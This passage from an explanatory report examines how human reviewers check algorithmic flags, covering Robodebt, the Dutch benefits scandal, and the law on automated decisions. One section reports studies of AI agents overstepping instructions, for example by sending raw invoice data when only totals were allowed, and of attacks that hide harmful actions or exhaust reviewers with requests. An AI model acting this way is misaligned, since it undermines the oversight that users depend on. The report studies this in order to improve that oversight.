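Reviewers may also follow a flag mainly when it fits what they already believe, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. They asked Dutch participants to make employment decisions about school teachers. Each participant saw a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. The participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, however, participants were more inclined to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

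Those participants were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time they didn't find the selective pattern either. They ran this version shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime-prediction system selectively trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer like this will catch some of the system's mistakes. But if she shares its bias against a certain group, she will tend to confirm wrong flags on members of that group and clear wrong flags on everyone else.

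### Bias cascades and snowballs

Forensic science offers the most developed account of how one person's conclusion affects the next person's. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) uses "bias cascade" for a single piece of biasing information that reaches several people. For example, a crime scene investigator learns that a suspect has a criminal record and mentions it to the fingerprint examiner, whose job is only to compare two prints. In a "bias snowball", each person also adds a bias of their own. The second examiner receives the original information plus the first examiner's biased conclusion, and the third receives both of these plus the second examiner's conclusion.

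When one piece of evidence influences how an examiner interprets the next, a court can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 20 before any evidence. An eyewitness picks him out, which multiplies the odds by ten, so they become 10 to 20, a probability of 33%. A DNA examiner then reports a match in a sample that was hard to interpret. If her finding is independent and equally strong, the odds rise to 100 to 20, or 83%. But if she called it a match only because she had heard about the eyewitness, her finding adds nothing and the probability is still 33%. A jury that doesn't know what she had heard will believe the higher figure. Line-ups held after facial recognition matches, as in Robert Dillon's case, can mislead a judge in the same way.

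Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that in one of Dror's early experiments, most of the fingerprint examiners changed their earlier judgments of the same prints when the researchers changed only the background information. The experiment involved only a handful of examiners, and some forensic scientists argue that background information doesn't always lead to error. Nobody knows how often snowballing bias causes wrongful convictions because, as Dror points out, the truth in most criminal cases is never known.

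In April 2024, a court in Oregon refused to let prosecutors tell the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting. Dror recommends that examiners study and document the crime scene evidence before they see anything from the suspect, and that laboratories withhold irrelevant background information from examiners. The English breast screening data also support hiding a colleague's decision from a reviewer.

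A reviewer therefore needs the original evidence but is often better off not seeing the earlier conclusion. The Dutch benefits reviewers were partly protected because they saw neither the model's score nor the reasons for it. Michigan's investigators had no such protection because they knew the computer's finding, and they often lacked the weekly wage data that could have disproved it.

### Too little evidence and too little time

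*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when reviewers get more of the evidence. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

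The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
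| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even the best-informed group approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions, so missing evidence explains only part of the problem.

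The fuller evidence also took longer to read. At these speeds, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the full log. If an agency gives its reviewers the full file but keeps the old daily target, they won't have time to use the extra evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found, from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, that time pressure also affected how closely software developers checked an agent's actions, as did trust, the importance of the task and the possible consequences.

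### Who gets the blame

People usually judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the result is the same, as Kahn and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. Confirming a flag can feel like inaction because it leaves the computer's result in place, whereas clearing the flag is a decision attributed to the reviewer.

The agency may also discover one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose a reviewer has no time to open the file and knows only that 25% of flags are right, as in the example of the agency that pays 100,000 people. Audits later catch half of the overpayments she clears, but only one in ten wrongly accused people gets the debt overturned. If she clears the case, she has a 12.5% chance of being caught in a mistake (half of 25%). If she confirms it, the chance is only 7.5% (a tenth of 75%). Confirming is therefore safer for her, although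 it is wrong three times as often.

Targets such as Robodebt's savings measure can strengthen this incentive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that reviewers who are judged by the number of cases they finish be able to overrule a system without harming their careers. The evidence that blame is a cause comes from general psychology and the incentives visible in these agencies, so it is weaker than the experimental evidence on automation bias and missing information.

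### How people approve an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

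Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses an AI model to assess each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers, for example if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the differences in the results are large and fit a common complaint about "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading requests because there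 are so many.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make its effect clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

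Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these overreaching actions. The figure is 32% when excluding a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people accepted and which did little harm.

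Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They picked "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but let through 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, though the study didn't test that explanation.

Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear people down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could worsen the problem. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, in which case the software would learn to allow actions nobody considered,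 much as a fraud model can learn from flags nobody checked.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to oversee them. Ben Green surveyed 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. In an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, for example, participants judged criminal defendants before trial with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap.

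Green's second argument is that the policies can also cause harm. A promise of human review makes a flawed system easier to defend, so an agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

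Robodebt gives his argument some support, since its manual step made the process look safer while officers still had to average incomes.

Defenders of human review can reply that those officers had no real authority, and that review works when people have enough time, the original evidence and the power to disagree. An agency can check for these conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the time reviewers spend with the time a competent review needs, and having them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It also recommends planting known errors among the cases, which would soon reveal reviewers who mostly defer to the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agencies can rotate reviewers between tasks and prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it.

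The best test of this reply is a randomised trial in child protection, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). It covered 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in one US county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care. The workers had information the algorithm didn't, including the details of the latest allegation, and were free to ignore the score.

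When teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries among children fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers' notes suggest that the score helped them focus on what had recently changed in a family. They didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but had to infer this from the data because the law and practical concerns ruled out a group without human judgement.

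The trial shows that professionals can use a score without deferring to it, which counts against the broadest version of Green's first argument. But all the teams had evidence and authority, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Time may matter less than the reply assumes, since the teams had only minutes for each family. The trial also compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't, whereas a benefits reviewer often receives a case only after a computer has flagged it. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, and a trial like this one is a good way to meet it.

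## What makes an early error hard to reverse?

After a reviewer confirms a wrong flag, someone may still be able to undo the result. How much they can undo depends on how far the case has moved through the chain, because later stages add obstacles.

### What is lost at each stage

| Obstacle to reversal | Where it usually begins | What Colin would need |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence disappears | Between the flag and the investigation | Payslips or bank statements from two years ago |
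| Other bodies copy the record | When the agency records a finding | A correction from everyone who holds a copy |
| The appeal deadline passes | After the sanction | An official or judge who will accept a late appeal |
| Money or a home is gone | During enforcement | A refund, plus compensation for what the loss led to |
| The harm is beyond repair | During or after enforcement | No remedy exists |

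Evidence tends to be lost first because it disappears even when nobody does anything, as Robodebt's recipients found when they looked for old payslips. Agencies also lose track of evidence. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in March 2026 that when the Dutch government began to compensate parents for the childcare benefits scandal, it could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onwards. Some of the disputed benefit years went back to 2007.

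An error in a record that has been copied is hard to reverse because, although each copy is easy to correct, the agency that made the mistake may not know who holds the copies and may have no authority over the holders. A missed deadline is simpler to fix because the only obstacle is a legal rule, which someone with the right powers can waive. In the latest Robodebt settlement, the judge admitted people who had registered late and reinstated 531 who had earlier opted out of the case.

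Refunds return money but not what it would have paid for. If the deductions from Colin's wages make him miss his rent and his landlord evicts him, a full refund from the agency won't get his flat back.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The planner can't restore the area after developing it but can always develop it later, so waiting has value if better information is expected. A planner who compares only today's estimates of average costs and benefits will miss this value and develop too readily. Henry called this the irreversibility effect, and it holds even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

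The same reasoning applies to penalties. Suppose a flag has a 25% chance of being right. Enforcing a correct flag gains the agency 4 units of value, and enforcing a wrong one does 10 units of permanent harm. The agency can also wait until it knows the truth, which loses 0.9 units, and then enforce only if the flag is right.

- Acting now is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 10 = −6.5.
- Waiting is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.9 = 0.1.

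Waiting is far better than acting now, and slightly better than dropping the case, which is worth 0. But if the agency can completely undo a wrong penalty for a loss of 1, acting now is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, so the agency should act now and correct any mistakes later.

Acting now and waiting bring the same gain from correct flags, so that gain doesn't affect the choice between them. If p is the chance that the flag is right, L the loss from a wrong penalty and w the cost of waiting, acting now is better only when (1 − p) × L is less than w. In this example, L would have to be below 1.2. With a permanent loss of 10, the flag would have to be right more than 91% of the time. Even the independent reviewer, who raised precision from 25% to 75%, would be well below that threshold.

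An agency that can undo a penalty doesn't always do so, and few people who never received a letter will get a reversal. Suppose only half of the people it wrongly penalises get one, with a loss of 1 each, and the rest bear the full loss of 10. The average loss is then 5.5, and acting now is worth about −3.1. The agency would have to reverse about 98% of its wrongful penalties for acting now to beat waiting.

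If the agency counts only its own costs, it may not see the problem. A refund might cost it 1 while the person bears most of the harm, so immediate enforcement looks worthwhile to the agency. This probably helps explain why the department, which judged Robodebt by its savings, collected money first and left people to object afterwards.

Waiting is useful only if the agency spends the time finding out what happened. Human Services held on to old mismatches for years, and the evidence got harder to find. An agency also isn't really waiting if it suspends a family's benefit in the meantime, as HMRC did in 2025. Sometimes delay is itself irreversible, because a school that waits for certainty about a real gun may lose its chance to act.

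### Paying back Robodebt

The money Robodebt collected was the easiest of its effects to reverse. In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion, according to AUSPUBLAW's summary of the Royal Commission's findings. The amount written off must include debts that people had already paid, because the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029* (2026) puts all the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people.

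The average refund was a little under A$2,000. Ben, who had hidden his wages, would have received a refund along with Ana, because excluding people like him would have meant investigating hundreds of thousands of people again.

Compensation for the harm took much longer. A class action settled in 2021 for A$112 million, including legal costs. About 394,000 people were due to share it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), so the average payment would be less than A$300.

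That settlement would normally have been final, but the Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the class action sought permission to appeal in 2024, and the government agreed to a new settlement before the case was heard. Justice Jonathan Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

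The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum. This consists of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million to run the scheme. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. It puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to include the cancelled debts and both settlements.

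Someone like Ana, who paid an averaged debt, can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Both groups can instead choose an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and has no cap on aggravated damages, but requires evidence and takes longer. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, more than eight years after averaging stopped.

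The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Justice Beach said "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

Repair schemes can miss people too. Only about 34.4% of the class registered for the new Robodebt settlement, and those who didn't will generally get nothing, even if Robodebt harmed them. The 2021 settlement hadn't required registration, but Justice Beach accepted the requirement because the new settlement scheme is more complex. He didn't treat the low rate as a sign of discontent, but he recognised that many members of the class probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Robodebt had treated people's failure to respond as confirmation of a debt, and some of those people could now miss out on compensation because they didn't register.

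The settlement payments could also have reduced the benefits of people still receiving them, if the money counted as income. A bill to exempt the money from such income rules passed in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The exemption also protects the money from government debt recovery.

Omni Bridgeway, which financed the reopened case, asked for 15% of the A$475 million compensation, or A$71.25 million. Justice Beach allowed A$35 million. He accepted that without the company's backing the claimants might have received nothing more, but found that it had taken on less risk than it argued. Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the company is challenging his decision. Its commission comes out of the compensation, so a successful appeal would leave less for claimants.

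### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government had to decide who had been a victim, which was a larger task than refunding a known set of debts. It expected several thousand victims when it began in 2020, but about 44,000 parents received compensation. The budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, and the government hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

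That date looks doubtful. By March 2026, officials had assessed whether each applicant was a victim but settled only about 3,300 of roughly 19,000 claims for additional damage, such as lost income. Four in five parents choose to have their claim handled by SGH, a foundation that listens to their story and works out an amount. SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need at least 675 to meet the target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The required rate implies a backlog of around 10,000 cases, which would take until mid-2029 to clear at the present pace.

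Parents also face irreversible choices. Both SGH and the ministry's online service offer standard amounts for each kind of damage. A parent who thinks her losses were greater can ask for an individual calculation, but she gives up the standard offer and may end up with less. The ministry admits that its repeated changes to the system led some parents to wait in case a better option appeared. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's argument that people have a reason to delay an irreversible choice when they may learn more later. The ministry has now promised to make no more changes and has set 31 March 2026 as the deadline for most new claims.

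Money cannot give children back the years they spent in care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that sisters Nora and Zoë Deceuninck, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to reassess the files of all children removed from affected families, but it isn't doing so for now. A finding that a removal was wrong would come too late for children who have since grown up, though it might still help a family whose child is living elsewhere.

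### Victims the repair missed, and others it added

The recovery operation used its own automated flag. The government had more than 70,000 applications to handle, so it had a computer pick out likely victims for a €30,000 payment using fixed criteria. Staff assessed the remaining applicants by hand. The computer's data included the old "intent or gross negligence" label, which had once barred parents from paying in instalments and could now help them qualify. The Algorithm Register's entry for the *KOT scheme* acknowledges that some people received money they weren't entitled to, while others with a valid claim waited a long time.

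A more serious problem arose with parents who had lost benefit because the office had no record of a reply to its letters. The office had kept no central record of its correspondence in manually handled cases, and officials assumed that its records of mass mailings were incomplete too. In 2020 they therefore decided to count a parent as a victim of bias if she said no letter had come and nobody could find a copy. Colleagues warned that so many letters were unlikely to have gone missing, but the policy stayed largely the same.

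In 2024, the redress organisation learned of a database that recorded when the office had sent its letters. The government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, checked the database for 130 parents who had received compensation on these grounds. Its report, *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026), found records of a request for information in all 130 cases and of a reminder in 129. Six parents had been compensated because they said they had replied, but the auditors found no timely reply from any of them.

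The audit gives good reason to think the office sent the letters, but the database contains dates, not the letters, and can't show that they arrived. The auditors drew no conclusion about who was a victim. In its reply, the ministry points out that a parent might have qualified for other reasons, such as the all-or-nothing rule. Once the redress organisation had accepted a parent because of a missing letter, it didn't look for those other reasons, so a dispatch record doesn't prove that her compensation was a mistake.

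In June 2026, seven unnamed people closely involved in the operation told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If they are right, at most about 55% of the compensated parents were victims, and the wrong awards cost at least €600 million. The ministry didn't explicitly deny the figure but said that nobody could establish it without reassessing every file. The audit makes a large number of wrong awards plausible, but it can't confirm 20,000.

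These errors can also propagate, because recognition as a victim gives a parent access to claims for additional damage and other help, and entitles her children to a payment. The ministry has since added a check for some of the smallest cases. If a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years, her later difficulties aren't automatically attributed to the scandal under the standard schemes. She must explain the connection or meet one of three conditions, such as having had an income at or below subsistence level.

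A stricter test at the start would have reduced the number of wrong awards, but it would also have rejected real victims whose letters or replies had been lost. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that NRC found the wrong awards made under the generous test delayed help for people the government had treated unjustly.

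The government has ruled out recovering the wrong payments, except where applicants gave false information on purpose or should have known they didn't qualify. Thousands of new repayment demands would look very much like the original scandal. The government will, however, use the database when it decides objections from parents who are still contesting their assessments. Two parents with the same missing letter could therefore get different results, depending on whether the office decided their case before or after it started checking the records.

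## What does the law require before a flag leads to a penalty?

Legal safeguards such as notice, reasons and a right of appeal usually attach to a "decision", and people can disagree about which of the four stages that is. If the decision in Colin's case is the demand for $7,200, the flag and the unanswered questionnaire are only preparation, and the law protects him only after he has lost the chance to settle the matter with a few payslips. If the flag counts as the decision, the agency has to justify it much earlier.

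A court may even find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive interest on his tax debt. Most of the judges held that the letter didn't bind the tax office, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision.

### When a score is already a decision

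Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law to make these decisions.

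In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" in Article 22 seems to give any agency that has an official sign the penalty. It was the first time the court had interpreted the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision.

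In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Otherwise there would have been a gap, because the lender made the formal decision but couldn't explain the score, while SCHUFA, the credit agency, could explain the score but hadn't made the formal decision. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling didn't ban credit scores, because the CJEU left a German court to decide whether national law authorised them.

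How the SCHUFA ruling applies to benefits depends on what happens after the flag. The fraud findings that MiDAS made by itself would be automated decisions even without the ruling. The Dutch risk model is a harder case. Reviewers didn't see the score and often cut benefits for unrelated reasons, so they can hardly have drawn strongly on it. But the score largely determined whose payments the office held back during the review, and a family like Elena's could wait months. A court might treat that delay as the decision.

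A court would also need evidence of how heavily officials rely on a flag, and the share of flags they confirm is a poor measure of this. In the earlier example of an agency that pays 100,000 people, a reviewer who deferred 70% of the time confirmed 79% of flags. If 95% of the flags had been right, a reviewer who never deferred would have confirmed 86%. Evidence of what the reviewers could see and how long they spent on each case would be more useful.

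### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer's credit as too weak. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of its ruling, states that the explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it.

A credit agency doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*. If the agency claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU also suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

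Ana's debt notice would have failed this test. The department could have passed it with two sentences telling her that it had assigned her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight and that she would owe nothing if she had earned nothing while on benefit. An explanation would have helped Elena less, because until 2019 she would still have had to pay the €11,520, even if she understood exactly how it resulted from a missing €40.

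### The EU AI Act and benefit fraud

The EU AI Act regulates systems by their intended use, so its safeguards can apply before anyone has made a decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a tool that flags applications for a fraud investigation as high-risk, even if a human case handler then takes over. The Commission reasons that the flag exposes an applicant to "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, but they place the safeguards at the first stage of the decision chain.

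The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. Authority matters because Robodebt's officers could see the problem with averaging but had instructions to average anyway.

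The agency must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a case like Colin's, which began two years after his claim and took more time to reach his wages.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official confirm the flag.

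The AI Act applies only to "AI systems", and its preamble excludes programs that simply carry out rules written by people. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a decision based on Robodebt's central calculation, which divided a year's wages by 26. Article 22 of the GDPR could cover such a decision.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed the duties for benefits systems shortly before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The new dates are in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

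| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in benefits and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

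A benefits model that enters service in November 2027 can therefore run until August 2030 without meeting the duties, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. The right to an explanation under Article 86 is not itself postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which has been postponed. Claimants probably can't use this right before December 2027 and will have to rely on the GDPR and national law until then.

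### Police use of facial recognition

The AI Act's duties for police also start in December 2027. Police who use facial recognition to search recorded images for a particular suspect will need approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. They won't need approval to initially identify a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

That exception might well cover a search like the one that led to Kimberlee Williams, if European police ran it themselves. The duty to record each use in the police file would be more helpful, because detectives in two of the three counties that sought her arrest had heard only that someone had "recognized" her.

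The Act also forbids police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a match. The word "solely" creates the same weakness here as in Article 22, since a detective who compares two photographs can argue that the match wasn't the only basis for an arrest.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. It wanted people to have a clear way to seek a review, and departments to explain their systems in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit these systems. The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. The Attorney-General's Department then consulted on a discussion paper, not a draft law, from November 2024 to January 2025.

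A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026 under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. Federal agencies and many companies will then have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, which could include raising a flag. Because a privacy policy is a general document, Ana could learn from it that the department used such a program, but not what the program had done with her A$26,000.

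Openness alone wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, because averaging continued for years after the minister heard about the flaw. An auditor would have been more useful if it had been able to obtain the department's legal advice and suspend the scheme. The Royal Commission's recommendation covers monitoring and auditing but doesn't mention a power to suspend.

### Due process in the United States

American courts decide under the Constitution whether a safeguard, such as a hearing, must come before the government acts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stopped someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard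 would place on the government.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that automation undermines these protections. An agency can't give proper notice if its system keeps no record of the rules it applied. Programmers can also change a policy when they turn it into code, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Her examples include Colorado's benefits system, where programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

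Citron proposes that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. Officials who hold hearings would learn about automation bias and have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies would test their software and publish its source code.

She also argues that courts should not weigh the cost of a safeguard against a single claim. If an expert charged $20,000 to examine the program that flagged Colin, the fee would be too high for a dispute over $1,800 in benefits. But the agency wrongly flagged 490 people, so an examination that cleared them all would cost about $41 per person.

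In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action over MiDAS, the Michigan Supreme Court had to decide which stage of the chain gave people a right to sue. Claimants had six months to take the first formal step against the state. The agency wanted to count from its fraud notices, which would have made the claims too late. In 2019, the court instead counted from when the agency took people's money, and two of the three named claimants had met that deadline. Colin would have benefited from this rule, since he learned about his case only when the agency took his tax refund. The later starting point helps people meet the deadline to sue, but they need rights at an earlier stage to prevent the penalty.

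In 2022, the court ruled four to three that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### Which safeguard protects which stage?

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it could have changed | Who could still lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that reaches the person | Between the flag and the investigation | Colin could have sent his payslips | People who no longer have records |
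| Burden of proof on the agency | Investigation | The department would have had to find out what Ana earned each fortnight | People who made a small mistake, like Elena |
| Access to the evidence | Investigation and appeal | Robert Dillon could have pointed to the search that didn't find his car nearby | People without the time or help to use it |
| Reasons | Sanction | Ana could have spotted the averaged income | People who can't disprove the result |
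| No collection during an appeal | Enforcement | Colin could have kept his wages while he contested the debt | People who miss the appeal deadline |

Notice, reasons, access to evidence and a pause in collection protect only people who respond. Putting the burden of proof on the agency also protects people who don't. In the earlier example where 60% of people ignored the agency's letter, 2,940 of the 4,900 people it had wrongly flagged never got a review. If the agency had been required to prove each debt, it couldn't have penalised them just for not responding.

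These safeguards would not have helped Elena much, because she really had missed a payment. She needed a rule that kept the penalty proportionate to the mistake.

### Do the safeguards slow down fraud control?

Legal requirements that protect people before a penalty will also benefit some who owe money. The gang behind the Bulgarian fraud collected benefits that the Dutch government paid in advance, so a ban on stopping any payment before a hearing would have helped the gang. Placing the burden of proof on the agency is also expensive. If the department had kept that burden under Robodebt, officers could have reviewed only the strongest cases, and Ben might have kept his A$5,850.

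There is little direct evidence on the cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for complying with the AI Act's rules on certain high-risk systems. That is small for a national benefits agency, but it may not include the largest cost, which is paying for the time staff need to judge cases properly.

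In the earlier example, the reviewer who deferred 70% of the time accepted 4,550 flags without judging them. At an hour per case, judging them would occupy about three full-time employees for a year. The agency would also miss 112 real overpayments that the deferring reviewer confirms, worth about $200,000 if each is $1,800, as in Colin's case. But it would avoid demanding about $5.6 million from 3,087 people who owe nothing.

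A pause before suspending payments also costs money. HMRC now gives families a month to reply before it suspends child benefit. In its 2025 rollout, before this change, it found 9,010 families ineligible but wrongly or needlessly stopped payments to 14,156 others. Paying the ineligible families for an extra month would have cost about £1 million, assuming each had one child and received the first-child rate of about £26 a week. HMRC could have tried to recover that money later.

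## How fast do errors build up when one AI agent takes many steps?

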